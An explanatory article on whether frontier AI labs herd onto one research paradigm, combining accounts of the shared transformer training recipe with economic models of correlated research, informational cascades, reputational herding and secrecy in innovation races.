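# Research herding and paradigm monoculture among frontier AI developers

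## What AI developers have in common and what herding means

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability currently available. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also counts Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence among the major Western labs. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM). These companies compete for customers, researchers and chips, yet they build their models in much the same way. Some researchers call this herding, while others think the labs have simply settled on the method that works. The disagreement matters because companies that all take the same approach may overlook things that a more varied field would find early.

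### The shared recipe

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. A transformer takes in text as a row of small pieces, roughly words, and passes them through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the network combine information from each word with information from every earlier word, so it can connect a pronoun at the bottom of a page to a name at the top in one step. The network then gives a probability for each possible next word.

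Those probabilities are useless until the network is trained, and the first and broadest stage of training is pre-training. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Brundage describes how the network tries to complete billions of sentences and the training procedure shifts the parameters a little after each mistake. The model picks up grammar, facts and some basic reasoning along the way. Developers need little judgement about what to teach at this stage. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the answer to "which data?" was always "everything". He thinks pre-trained models from different companies come out nearly the same because the companies feed them the same data.

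The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In the early versions, people rated a model's answers and the training favoured the kind they liked. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how labs increasingly use tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems and mathematical proofs. The model works on a problem, sometimes for many thousands of steps, and a program grades its solution. That grade is the training signal for every step the model took. Labs do have to choose what to teach at this stage, and Sutskever sees the first real differences between their models here. He also suspects that researchers, without quite meaning to, take their training tasks from the public tests on which they want a new model to do well. If so, labs share a target even in the part of training where they have the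 most freedom.

The remaining ingredient is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that describe how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. A company with such a formula knows roughly what it will get for its money. Sutskever calls this a very low-risk way to invest, and contrasts it with telling researchers to come up with something. Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, recalls that scaling up repeatedly brought improvements there. The labs have since shifted their emphasis from the first training stage to the second. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in January that the labs were concentrating on compute for reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model,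 GPT-4o.

Outsiders can check more of this for some labs than for others. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* collects diagrams and fact sheets for 102 language models, up to September 2026. Many of the models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are missing, and the only OpenAI models are GPT-2 and GPT-OSS, which anyone can download. The evidence that the most capable American models share a recipe therefore comes largely from staff, former staff and analysts. Their accounts agree on the broad outline, which is enough to support the claim, but the models could still differ considerably in detail. Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models* says that the big companies stake nearly all their research and capital spending on pre-trained transformers. The labs do not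 publish research budgets by method, so "nearly all" is a judgement. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is not certain that the recipe is enough and gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

### Herding, convergence and monoculture

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had just left Meta, explicitly accused Silicon Valley of herding. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech 'herd'*, a reprint of a New York Times article, quotes his complaint that "everyone in Silicon Valley has to work on the same thing", which leaves little room for approaches that may be more promising in the long run. Sutskever has made a similar argument, saying that scaling crowded out other approaches until there were "more companies than ideas". Both men run start-ups that promise investors a different approach, so neither is neutral, but both know the large labs from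 the inside.

Economists have studied herding in financial markets for much longer. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say that an investor herds when she would have bought on her own judgement but backs out because she finds that others stayed away. Similarly, an AI lab herds if its small experiments favour a design other than the transformer, but its managers close the project after learning that every rival has stuck with the transformer, even though the lab's own results haven't changed. Herding in AI research means choosing a research line because others chose it, or because rewards favour similarity, beyond what one's own evidence supports. The part about rewards covers a researcher who privately prefers another method but expects employers to pay more for the familiar one.

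Convergence looks the same from outside whether labs copy one another or reach the same conclusion independently. In the independent case, several labs study the same public results and each concludes that large transformers are the most promising approach, as it would have done had the others not existed. Bikhchandani and Sharma call the equivalent in markets "spurious herding", in which people who face similar decisions with similar information decide alike, and they consider it efficient. That seems too generous for research, because a second lab that makes the same discovery adds much less for the world than the first did, whereas a second investor who buys a good share still earns the return on it. Labs can each reason well and still leave the second-best idea untested. Economic models of competition for a prize make this problem precise.

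Herding can be hard to distinguish from responding to evidence in AI, because competitors often learn of a rival's choice and its results at the same time. When a company releases a model that does something new, they learn both what it invested in and that the thing can be done. Sutskever says of a future breakthrough that its release would not show others how to do it, but would show that something different is possible, "and that is information". A lab that changes course after such a release is mostly responding to evidence, while one that does so because a rival has hired two hundred people for a project with no results yet is closer to herding.

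A paradigm is a shared set of methods and assumptions about how to build AI, at present mainly large transformers with pre-training and reinforcement learning. A monoculture exists when nearly all effort goes into one paradigm, whether because of herding, convergence or the price of chips. Correlated search means that research efforts tend to succeed or fail together because they try similar things. Monoculture and correlated search usually occur together, but labs within one paradigm might test quite different training methods, data and tasks, and then some could succeed where others failed.

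In the same article, Rayan Krishnan, who runs the model-testing company Vals AI, replies to LeCun that language models keep getting better and that progress is not slowing. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, agrees with LeCun that language models are no path to true intelligence, but calls them increasingly useful and LeCun's alternatives unproven. Continued progress weakens the prediction of a dead end and gives each lab a good reason of its own to stay with the recipe. But it can't rule out herding, because labs that copy one another may well be copying a good approach.

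Counting the labs that share a method won't show whether they are herding either. A 2015 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also titled *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, criticises earlier research for treating clusters of similar trades as herds, since investors who all react to one public announcement would produce the same clusters. By the same reasoning, a survey that found every lab using transformers would establish a monoculture but provide almost no evidence about herding.

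A record of what each lab knew when it made its choice would be more useful. If a lab dropped an alternative after its own tests went badly, that points to convergence. If it dropped the alternative while tests still looked promising, and the only new information was a rival's launch date, herding is the better explanation. Most such records are internal to the companies, and former employees' recollections are at best a partial substitute.

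Secrecy offers another way to tell convergence from imitation. Sutskever declined to tell Patel his ideas about learning, saying that people in the field no longer discuss everything freely. If labs that cannot see one another's work still arrive at the same design, that is good evidence for convergence, provided that nobody brought the design from one lab to another when changing jobs. If designs drift apart once labs stop publishing, imitation probably explained more of their earlier similarity than it seemed to.

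Bikhchandani and Sharma note that when a herd has gone wrong, new information can start a herd in the opposite direction. So if AI labs suddenly changed direction together on little new information, that would also suggest herding, because labs that each follow their own results should shift at different times and by different amounts.

Assessing whether labs' searches are correlated requires evidence of which labs made each discovery, when they made it, and which problems stalled all of them at the same time. Dates alone can mislead. Brundage writes that competitors usually matched each advance within months, by broadly similar methods. That pattern would result from parallel research, in which the labs were already searching in the same place, but also from quick copying, in which they may have been searching in different places until one of them found something.

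### Why it matters for the pace of AI

The similarity of AI labs matters to a long-running debate about whether AI will improve smoothly or in jumps. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it will improve smoothly, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and profited from it in the meantime. This argument depends on competition, since with enough well-funded rivals looking for an edge, no large improvement should go unused. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it as the claim that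 AI companies would make any trivial change that improved their product tenfold. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* reports a common, related view that no single project could plausibly out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

All of this assumes that the rivals, between them, try the promising ideas. Christiano was fairly open about that premise when he debated the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects jumps (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He predicted heavy spending on "all of the relevant technologies", and said that things on which people have spent little are easier to improve. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that fast local progress happens mostly in areas that have not yet had much attention. He explained the leap in computer Go that way, saying that hardly anyone had invested in better Go programs before.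 His prediction therefore depends on spending being spread across all the relevant technologies. If the labs spend vast sums on AI but put nearly all of it into one recipe, an alternative can remain about as neglected as Go programs once were, and could in principle produce a sudden advance.

Suppose, for illustration, that six labs each have a 10% chance of finding a certain breakthrough. If their efforts are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. If their efforts are perfectly correlated, either all six succeed or none does, and the chance of a breakthrough is 10%, the same as with one lab. An observer who thinks the two cases equally likely should estimate a 28% chance, roughly what three independent labs would have.

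Each lab's chance of making the breakthrough is 10% however correlated the labs are, so a manager who looks only at her own company's prospects would notice no difference. But if the same chances applied afresh every year, the world would wait an average of about two years for the breakthrough with independent labs and ten years with perfectly correlated ones. Perfectly correlated labs would all make the breakthrough together, while among independent labs it would belong to exactly one of them about three times in four. Variety therefore also makes it more likely that one company has the breakthrough alone for a while.

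A defender of the labs would object that the example assumes the same 10% chance of success whether or not the labs herd. Labs crowd on to a research line because they think it is the best one available, and they may be right. If the popular line had a 47% chance of success, six labs that succeeded or failed together on it would do as well as six independent labs with a 10% chance each. The harm from correlated search therefore depends on how much better the popular line is than the neglected ones, which is hard to find out while hardly anyone is working on those.

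## Why competition for a prize leads to similar research projects

Companies' research can be too similar even if none of them copies another and all of them judge the odds correctly. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in the context of patents and new products, and they trace it to how inventors earn money. A company wants to make a discovery itself, while everybody else just wants somebody to make it, so the company may choose a different project from the one that would be best for everybody else.

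### Two firms after one discovery

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) examines whether competition produces too many "multiples", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for cases in which several people make the same discovery at about the same time. Multiples aren't necessarily a waste, because when nobody knows which project will work, it makes sense to run several, and sometimes more than one will succeed.

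In their model, two firms each choose a project from a line numbered from 0 to 1. Projects that are close together on the line tend to succeed or fail together. Projects in the middle are conventional, and costs rise towards either end because unusual research is more expensive. Firm 1's project produces a result of quality x1, and firm 2's produces a result of quality x2. Society uses only the better result, so it gains the larger of x1 and x2. The firm with the better result collects its full value, and the other firm gets nothing.

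Society's expected gain is therefore the sum of the two firms' expected winnings, but firm 1 cares only about its own. If firm 1 moves to a more unusual project, firm 2 becomes more likely to succeed when firm 1 fails. Society benefits, but firm 1 earns nothing from this, so it chooses a project too similar to its rival's. Proposition 2 of the paper proves that the two projects end up more highly correlated than would be best for society. The proof needs a technical assumption that good and bad results mirror each other, but it doesn't rely on the usual complaints about research markets, because in the model the winner receives the full value of its discovery, the number of firms is fixed, and neither firm is risk-averse.

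Proposition 3 gives the same result for research that can only succeed or fail. All projects cost the same, but those in the middle are most likely to succeed. The result holds even if the winner doesn't take everything, as long as a firm earns more by succeeding alone than by succeeding together with its rival.

Suppose that two firms each choose a project at a position a between 0 and 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.4 − 0.8(a − 0.5)², which is 40% in the middle and 20% at the ends. The correlation between two projects is one minus the distance between them, so identical projects have a correlation of 1 and projects at opposite ends are independent. A firm earns 2 if it succeeds alone and 1 if both succeed.

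If both firms chose the middle, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a discovery would be 40%. Moving apart lowers each firm's own chance of success but makes it less likely that both fail. The best positions for society are about 0.75 and 0.25, where each firm succeeds 35.1% of the time, the correlation between their successes is 0.50, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 46.4%. Competing firms instead settle at about 0.60 and 0.40, where each succeeds 39.2% of the time, the correlation is 0.80, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 43.9%.

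Competition also hurts the firms, each of which would expect to earn 0.44, compared with 0.46 at the positions that are best for society. Neither would stay at those positions, though, because each could earn more by moving in while the other stayed put. If only firm 1 moved in, to about 0.59, its expected earnings would rise to 0.49 and firm 2's would fall to 0.41. A company that owned both firms would keep the projects apart.

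The loss in this example is small. If the chances were the same every year, the average wait for the discovery would be 2.3 years instead of 2.2. Competition also stops the firms from choosing identical projects, because a shared success pays each firm only half as much. So the model supports the claim that rivals will choose projects that are too similar, but not that they will all choose the same one.

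### Technologies that nobody can sell yet

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, the winner receives the prize as soon as it has a result. Someone working on an alternative to the transformer may have to wait much longer, because the alternative could improve a great deal and still be worse than a transformer. Acemoglu studied this situation in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011), using cars as an example. Until the 2000s, almost all transport industry research went into petrol vehicles, even though people widely expected a large market for alternatives later.

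Acemoglu's simplest model has two periods and one scientist, who divides her time between the current technology and an alternative. In the first period, only the current technology sells. In the second, the alternative replaces it with probability p. Before the second period, with probability v, someone else improves on whatever she achieved, sells the improved version and pays her nothing.

Suppose that spending a share x of her time on a technology gives her a √x chance of improving it, and that an improvement raises quality by 20%. Let p be 0.5 and v be 0.8. An improvement to the current technology pays for one full period and has a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) of paying for another, while an improvement to the alternative has only that 10% chance of paying at all. The expected payoffs are therefore in the ratio of 1.1 to 0.1, or 11 to 1. Because her chance of success rises with the square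 root of the time she spends, she does best to divide her time in the ratio of the squared payoffs, 121 to 1, which gives the alternative 0.8% of it.

A planner who wanted the most value for society would also count what later scientists build on her work. Including that value raises the two payoffs to 1.58 and 0.58, and the alternative's share of her time to 11.9%. The chance of an early improvement to the alternative would rise from 9% to 34%, while the chance of improving the current technology would fall from 99.6% to 93.9%.

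If nobody ever improved on her work, she and the planner would both choose 10%, so later improvers cause the whole gap between their choices. When improvers are certain to arrive, she spends no time on the alternative. Acemoglu's fuller model, with many scientists and technologies that go out of use at random, has an outcome in which every scientist works on current technologies. If technologies go out of use often enough, society would do better with some work on their successors.

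Real cases are hard to judge by this standard. Acemoglu points out that even several cases in which earlier work on an alternative would have paid off can't show that the work was a good bet at the time. Similarly, finding an old, ignored AI paper that later turned out to be right doesn't show that pursuing its idea was a good bet when it was published.

Acemoglu's remedy is variety among researchers. Some are unusually good at the work an alternative needs, or enjoy it, and others believe that the change will come sooner than their colleagues expect. They will work on the alternative even when a typical scientist would earn more elsewhere, which gives society some of the variety that market incentives alone would not produce. LeCun, who thinks that language models are a dead end, is an example. Acemoglu considers the remedy partial, and in AI these researchers also need someone to pay for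 their chips.

The economist Samuel Kortum was only partly persuaded. His *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012) presents a simpler model in which the alternative is easier to improve than the current technology. The market divides researchers between the two, while the planner assigns all of them to the alternative. The planner therefore chooses less variety than the market, even though the market puts too few researchers on the alternative. For AI, this means that how well the field is searching depends on whether the approaches that could replace the current one get enough work, and the number of different approaches is a poor measure of that.

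Kortum also doubted that the fear of later improvers holds alternatives back. He argued that electric cars were poor because batteries were poor, and that better batteries needed a large group of talented people who could learn from one another. In Acemoglu's model, each extra researcher makes an alternative less attractive to the next one, because an improvement gets overtaken sooner. Kortum suspected that each extra researcher makes it more attractive until the field reaches a critical mass. He called this speculative, but it implies a different policy. If he is right, one big push could make an alternative self-sustaining, while in Acemoglu's model the incentive to neglect it would remain.

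### The best problems and the easiest ones

Labs also have to choose which problems to solve, for example whether to put their next hundred researchers on programming or on controlling robots. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competition leads too many researchers to work on the most rewarding problems and solve them too soon.

Researchers can solve a valuable problem too soon. The simplest example has two researchers, two periods, and two problems worth 3 and 1. One researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it in one period. Two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance, so the second adds only 1/8. In the second period, both work on the most valuable problem left. If both also start on the more valuable problem, the total expected value is 2.50. If they start on different problems, it is 2.55, because they duplicate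 less work and may still have the more valuable problem to work on together later.

Neither of them will choose the lesser problem, though. Whoever did would expect to earn 0.90 instead of 1.25, while the other's expected earnings would rise from 1.25 to 1.65. Hopenhayn and Squintani attribute this to the fact that nobody owns an open problem. An owner would hire researchers only as long as each one added enough to justify the wage. Patents don't help, because they give rights over the solution, and everyone has chosen what to work on before there is one.

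Their rough estimates of the damage vary widely. If researchers never change problems, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the market's. If researchers can switch at a cost and new problems keep arriving, the market achieves only 28% of the possible value in one calculation, and 17% when the switching cost is close to zero. Lower switching costs make the result worse because they draw larger crowds to the best problems, and all the switching uses up the gains. These figures depend on estimates of what patents are worth, so the direction of the effect is more useful for thinking about AI than its size.

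Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms may also race for easy projects instead of more valuable ones, and that patents and prizes may not correct this. A good policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't, which patent offices can't observe.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) illustrates the race with a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, and the drug is worth 6. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because fewer people still need it. Starting with the vaccine therefore yields 13 in total and starting with the drug yields 11, but the drug is quicker to develop. A patient firm with no rivals would start with the vaccine, since it will earn the value of both. A firm with nineteen equal rivals has only a one in twenty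 chance of making the second discovery, so it cares mostly about winning the first. If the drug is quick enough to develop, the firm starts with the drug. Adding more rivals strengthens the incentive to do so, even though that order yields less in total.

They then estimated the effect for the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments began large vaccine subsidies. The best allocation for society would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines. Most of that gap would disappear if firms earned the full social value of what they invent, and only a small part comes from racing. This is some of the best evidence that racing distorts research in practice, but it also suggests racing matters less than inventors earning too little from the most useful inventions.

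### When rivalry drives firms apart

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that tougher competition, meaning any change that lowers firms' profits, increases the variety of approaches and reduces duplication. In its model, exactly one of many approaches will work, and all are equally likely to be the right one. Some approaches cost more to try than others, and each firm can pursue several. Many firms try the cheap approaches and few try the expensive ones.

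Firms that make the same discovery have to compete to sell it. The harder they compete, the less the discovery is worth to each firm, and the more attractive it is to try something nobody else is trying. The same thing happens in Dasgupta and Maskin's success-or-failure model. The table below uses the earlier example, in which a sole winner earns 2, and changes only what each firm earns if both succeed.

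| Each firm's payoff if both succeed | Correlation between projects | Each firm's chance of success | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.93 | 39.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 37.7% | 45.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 35.1% | 46.4% |

Competition produces the best outcome for society when firms earn nothing if both succeed. Each firm then makes money only when it succeeds and its rival fails, which is when society needs its success. Firms choose projects that are too similar when they can also make money from discoveries a rival would have made anyway.

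The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Letina compares tougher competition with milder competition, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare competition with an ideal. Letina also finds that firms try too few approaches in a large class of markets where they sell identical products, a result consistent with Dasgupta and Maskin's.

Dasgupta and Maskin's model and Letina's differ on mergers. In the example above, a single owner of both firms would choose more varied projects. In Letina's model, a merger reduces variety or leaves it unchanged, unless it also makes the firms more efficient. The results differ because Dasgupta and Maskin fix the number of projects at two, whereas Letina's firms choose how many approaches to fund. If two AI labs merged, the effect on variety would probably depend on whether the new company kept both research programmes running.

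Another of Dasgupta and Maskin's results, Proposition 5, counts against the idea that competition makes firms avoid risk. They show that competing firms take too much risk when project outcomes are independent and very good results are not too rare. In their illustration, firm 2's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Firm 1 can choose a project with the same range, or one with the same average that ranges from 3 to 6.

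When both firms' projects have the same range, each firm expects to win 2.33. If firm 1 takes the riskier project, it expects 2.61 and firm 2 expects 2.28. The expected value of the better result rises from 4.67 to 4.89, so society gains 0.22 while firm 1 gains 0.28. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, firm 1 would still choose it, even though society would be worse off.

Riskiness alone is therefore a weak explanation for why labs neglect an approach. Competing labs can all take large risks and still pursue similar projects. For instance, several labs might each spend heavily on a training run ten times larger than any before, and all get disappointing results for the same reason.

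*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) gives another reason to expect variety. When people use AI to produce content and compete for customers, content that resembles everyone else's is worth less, so the market favours AI models that differ. But this demand is for variety in what the models produce, which a lab could meet by training a transformer to write in an unusual style. Products can therefore vary even if there is a monoculture in research.

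### Which assumptions fit AI labs

Frontier AI is not currently a winner-takes-all market, and the company in second place still earns a great deal. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes how Anthropic started well behind OpenAI and then overtook it. Extrapolating recent revenue to a full year gives about $81 billion for Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and about $70 billion for OpenAI, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

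According to the table above, generous rewards for a shared success make projects more alike. A lab's reason to differ depends on how much more it would earn if its main rival had failed, which nobody knows. If one company would have taken the revenue of both, succeeding alone is worth about twice as much as succeeding together, as in the first worked example. If customers would have spent much less with only one supplier, the labs have even less reason to differ.

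The market has also become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that a standard index of concentration for language-model services fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. A monopoly would score 10,000, and the drop is roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. In Letina's account, this change should encourage variety if it lowers profits, but in Bryan and colleagues' account, more rivals lead to more racing towards quick results. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

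Labs may also care more about a future prize than about present revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models them as competitors for commercial leadership, where arriving earlier improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. This seems more realistic than a strict winner-takes-all contest. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would race at an assumed speed, so the model can't show how strongly the prize motivates real labs. The modeled labs also all advance along a single scale of capability, so they can't choose different directions.

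Patents seem to protect AI methods poorly, since Google's competitors built their businesses on Google's transformer. Secrecy may not protect a method for long either because, as Sutskever points out, rivals learn from a release what is possible. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate from a history of the transistor that perhaps 25 organisations could have built one by the end of 1947 if they had known it could work. If AI labs can match a discovery within months, as Brundage says they usually have, the first lab collects much less than the discovery's full value.

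Such fast followers make Acemoglu's v high, and scientists neglect alternatives most when v is high. But his model fits AI badly in another way, because its scientist has to wait for the market to change and can't speed that up, while an AI lab that made an alternative better than the transformer could switch to it and sell it immediately. The model is therefore most convincing for the early stages of developing an alternative, when each improvement still leaves it worse than the transformer and others can use the published results for free. The last step might be very profitable, so every lab would like someone else to take the earlier ones.

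Hopenhayn and Squintani assume a fixed supply of researchers. That is reasonable over a year or two, since experienced AI researchers are scarce, but less so over a decade. Their point about ownership fits AI well, because no lab can reserve a problem such as long-term memory for itself.

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, each firm runs a single project, while a large AI lab runs many at once. A lab that backs two different approaches benefits if either works, so it has a stronger reason to vary its own projects than to differ from its rivals. But its researchers may compete with one another for credit. Dasgupta and Maskin think that scientists' desire to be first works much like a commercial prize, and they complain that academics work on projects that are "far too similar". The same bias could arise inside a lab even if its managers wanted variety.

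The firms in Dasgupta and Maskin's model know the odds of every project. AI labs usually don't, and a lab that is unsure what will work may take a rival's choice of project as evidence that the project is promising.

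## Copying rivals when no one knows what will work

A lab that can't tell which research will succeed has good reason to watch its rivals, because they may know something it doesn't. But its rivals are watching other labs too. Two papers from 1992 showed that sensible people who watch each other can make the wrong choice, even when nobody gains anything by agreeing with the others.

### Informational cascades

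Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everybody knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what that tip was. It cancels her own, so she goes by the 51% chance and chooses A as well. The third person learns nothing from her choice, because she would have gone to A whatever her tip, so he faces the same decision she did and also chooses A. All 100 end up in A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

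If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known about it and gone to B, and so would everyone after him. Her decision to copy the first person is reasonable, but it harms everybody behind her in the queue. Banerjee points out that people who didn't yet know their places in the queue might agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. He thinks similar copying happens when academics pick a "hot" research topic.

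*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how often a group makes the wrong choice when its members can copy those who chose before them. A cascade begins when someone does best by copying her predecessors regardless of her own information. To apply the model to AI, suppose that labs decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each lab runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see what earlier labs decided, but not their test results.

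The first lab follows its test. The second makes the same decision if its own test agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't, because the two results cancel out. If both labs adopt the method and the third lab's test comes out badly, the third lab still adopts it. It knows that the first lab had a good result and that the second probably did, so it puts the chance that the method is good at 57% despite its own bad result. The third lab would have adopted the method whatever its test showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position, as is every lab after it. If the first two labs disagree, the third relies on its own test and the process starts again.

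When the method is good, the first two labs both adopt it 59.5% of the time, both reject it 19.5% of the time and split 21% of the time. Since a split restarts the process, the long-run chance of a mistaken cascade is 19.5 divided by 79, or about 25%. A lab that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching other labs reduces the error rate by only about five percentage points. Six labs that pooled their test results and went with the majority would be wrong only 16% of the time, and eleven would be wrong 8% of the time. Cascades also start early, with a 96% chance that one is under way after four labs.

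A respected leader can make things worse. If the first lab's test is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second lab immediately copies the first lab's choice, and so do all the others. The whole field is then wrong whenever the first lab is, which is nearly 30% of the time.

Cascades break easily, though, because they rest on information from only a few early choosers. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public result less informative than one lab's private test can make later labs consult their own tests again. If tests are right 75% of the time, the thousandth chooser has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade when all results stay private, and a 98% chance when an average of ten results in a thousand become public.

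The basic model also makes every choice all-or-nothing. If investors can choose how much to invest, the amounts reveal how confident they are and the herd disappears. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds return once investors can also choose when to invest. Being able to vary the amount may matter even less for AI labs, because rivals seldom find out whether a lab has put 5% or 50% of its researchers on an alternative to the transformer.

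*Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) builds the same logic into a model of a whole economy. Investors in the model watch one another to judge a new technology of unknown quality, and a technology that turns out to be unproductive can set off a boom followed by a bust.

### Failing in company

Cascades can happen even if nobody cares how their choices look to others, but managers usually do care. Scharfstein and Stein argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial information of their own because they worry about their reputations in the labour market.

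In their model, some managers are good judges of a project and the rest are guessing. Neither the managers nor their future employers know who is which. Good judges tend to see the same evidence, so agreeing with another manager is itself a sign of good judgement. For illustration, suppose that half of all managers are good judges, who all see the same evidence, and that this evidence points the right way 90% of the time. An employer who takes managers' choices at face value would then put these chances on a manager being a good judge, starting from 50%:

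| What the manager did | If the project succeeds | If the project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backed it, as a rival did | 66% | 33% |
| Backed it when the rival declined | 60% | 7% |
| Declined when the rival backed it | 7% | 60% |

A manager who fails along with a rival may have seen evidence that would have fooled any good judge, an excuse that a manager who fails alone doesn't have. Succeeding alone also earns slightly less credit than succeeding together. If a rival backs a project that began with even odds, and the manager's own evidence is against it, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the odds are still even. But backing the project gives the manager an average reputation of 50%, compared with 33% for declining, so following the rival is the safer career move.

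Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, show that managers will usually herd even if good judges don't see the same evidence. Employers reward being right, so a manager prefers whichever choice is more likely to look right, regardless of how much money is at stake. Suppose a rival has invested, the manager's own evidence is bad, and the project now has a 55% chance of earning $100 million and a 45% chance of losing $150 million. Investing would lose the owners $12.5 million on average, but it would make the manager look better.

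In November 2025, Sutskever described scaling to Patel as a low-risk investment that attracts companies because its returns are predictable. Predictable returns would appeal even to a company with no rivals, run by people with no career worries, so his remark is little evidence of reputational herding, in which managers copy rivals because they fear failing alone.

The two motives could easily reinforce each other. A manager whose huge training run disappoints can point to the scaling law that predicted success and to the rivals who did the same. Sutskever expects that if the current approach stalls, it "will all look very similar" across the companies. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, no single manager takes much blame for that kind of shared failure.

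The empirical studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite come from finance, where security analysts tend to make the same forecasting errors. Even there, shared errors could reflect shared information. Careers would provide a better test for AI. If research directors lose more standing after a failed attempt to replace the transformer than after an equally expensive failure to improve it, concern for reputation is probably leading labs to pursue similar research. Sutskever's case suggests otherwise, since investors had given Safe Superintelligence $3 billion to pursue ideas that he wouldn't describe in public. But he was already famous, and the model is about people whose ability is still in doubt.

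### Failures that nobody announces

Labs publicise their successes and have little reason to tell competitors what didn't work. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) contrast two episodes in mathematics. Andrew Wiles worked in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem for eight years and published an old paper every six months so that colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing. In the Polymath Project, 27 mathematicians posted their ideas on a blog, including the bad ones, and solved a difficult problem in 37 days.

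Their model has two firms and two lines of research. The risky line may lead to a valuable discovery or to a dead end, and the safe line leads to a smaller but certain reward. Both firms start on the risky line. Everybody sees a success, but only the firm that hits a dead end knows about it, and neither firm can see which line the other is on. A firm that finds a dead end moves to the safe line and lets its rival waste time on the risky one. It doesn't tell the rival because it would then have to compete for the safe reward.

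This secrecy causes two kinds of loss. First, a firm wastes effort exploring a line of research that its rival already knows is hopeless. Second, a firm that hears of no success from its rival begins to suspect that the rival has found a dead end and left, so it may give up on a good line.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with drug development. The risky drug has a 17% chance of being possible and would be worth $1.4 billion, while the safe one is worth $87 million. One firm makes discoveries two and a half times as fast as the other. After 36 months without news, the slower firm puts the chance that the risky drug is possible at only about 6% and switches to the safe one. On average, each successful risky drug takes the two firms a combined 14.9 years of research and costs them $499 million. If they told each other about their dead ends, it would take 11 years and cost $382 million.

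The overall loss is 12% to 13% of the value the firms could have created together, and nearly all of it comes from duplication. The loss hardly depends on how profitable the safe line is. Even if the safe line's net return is only $1, each firm has a reason to keep quiet, and the loss is still 12%.

A planner in charge of both firms would also keep them on the same line. Both would work on the risky drug until one learned the answer, then both would switch to the safe drug. The waste in this model comes entirely from secrecy, so the model doesn't support an argument for variety.

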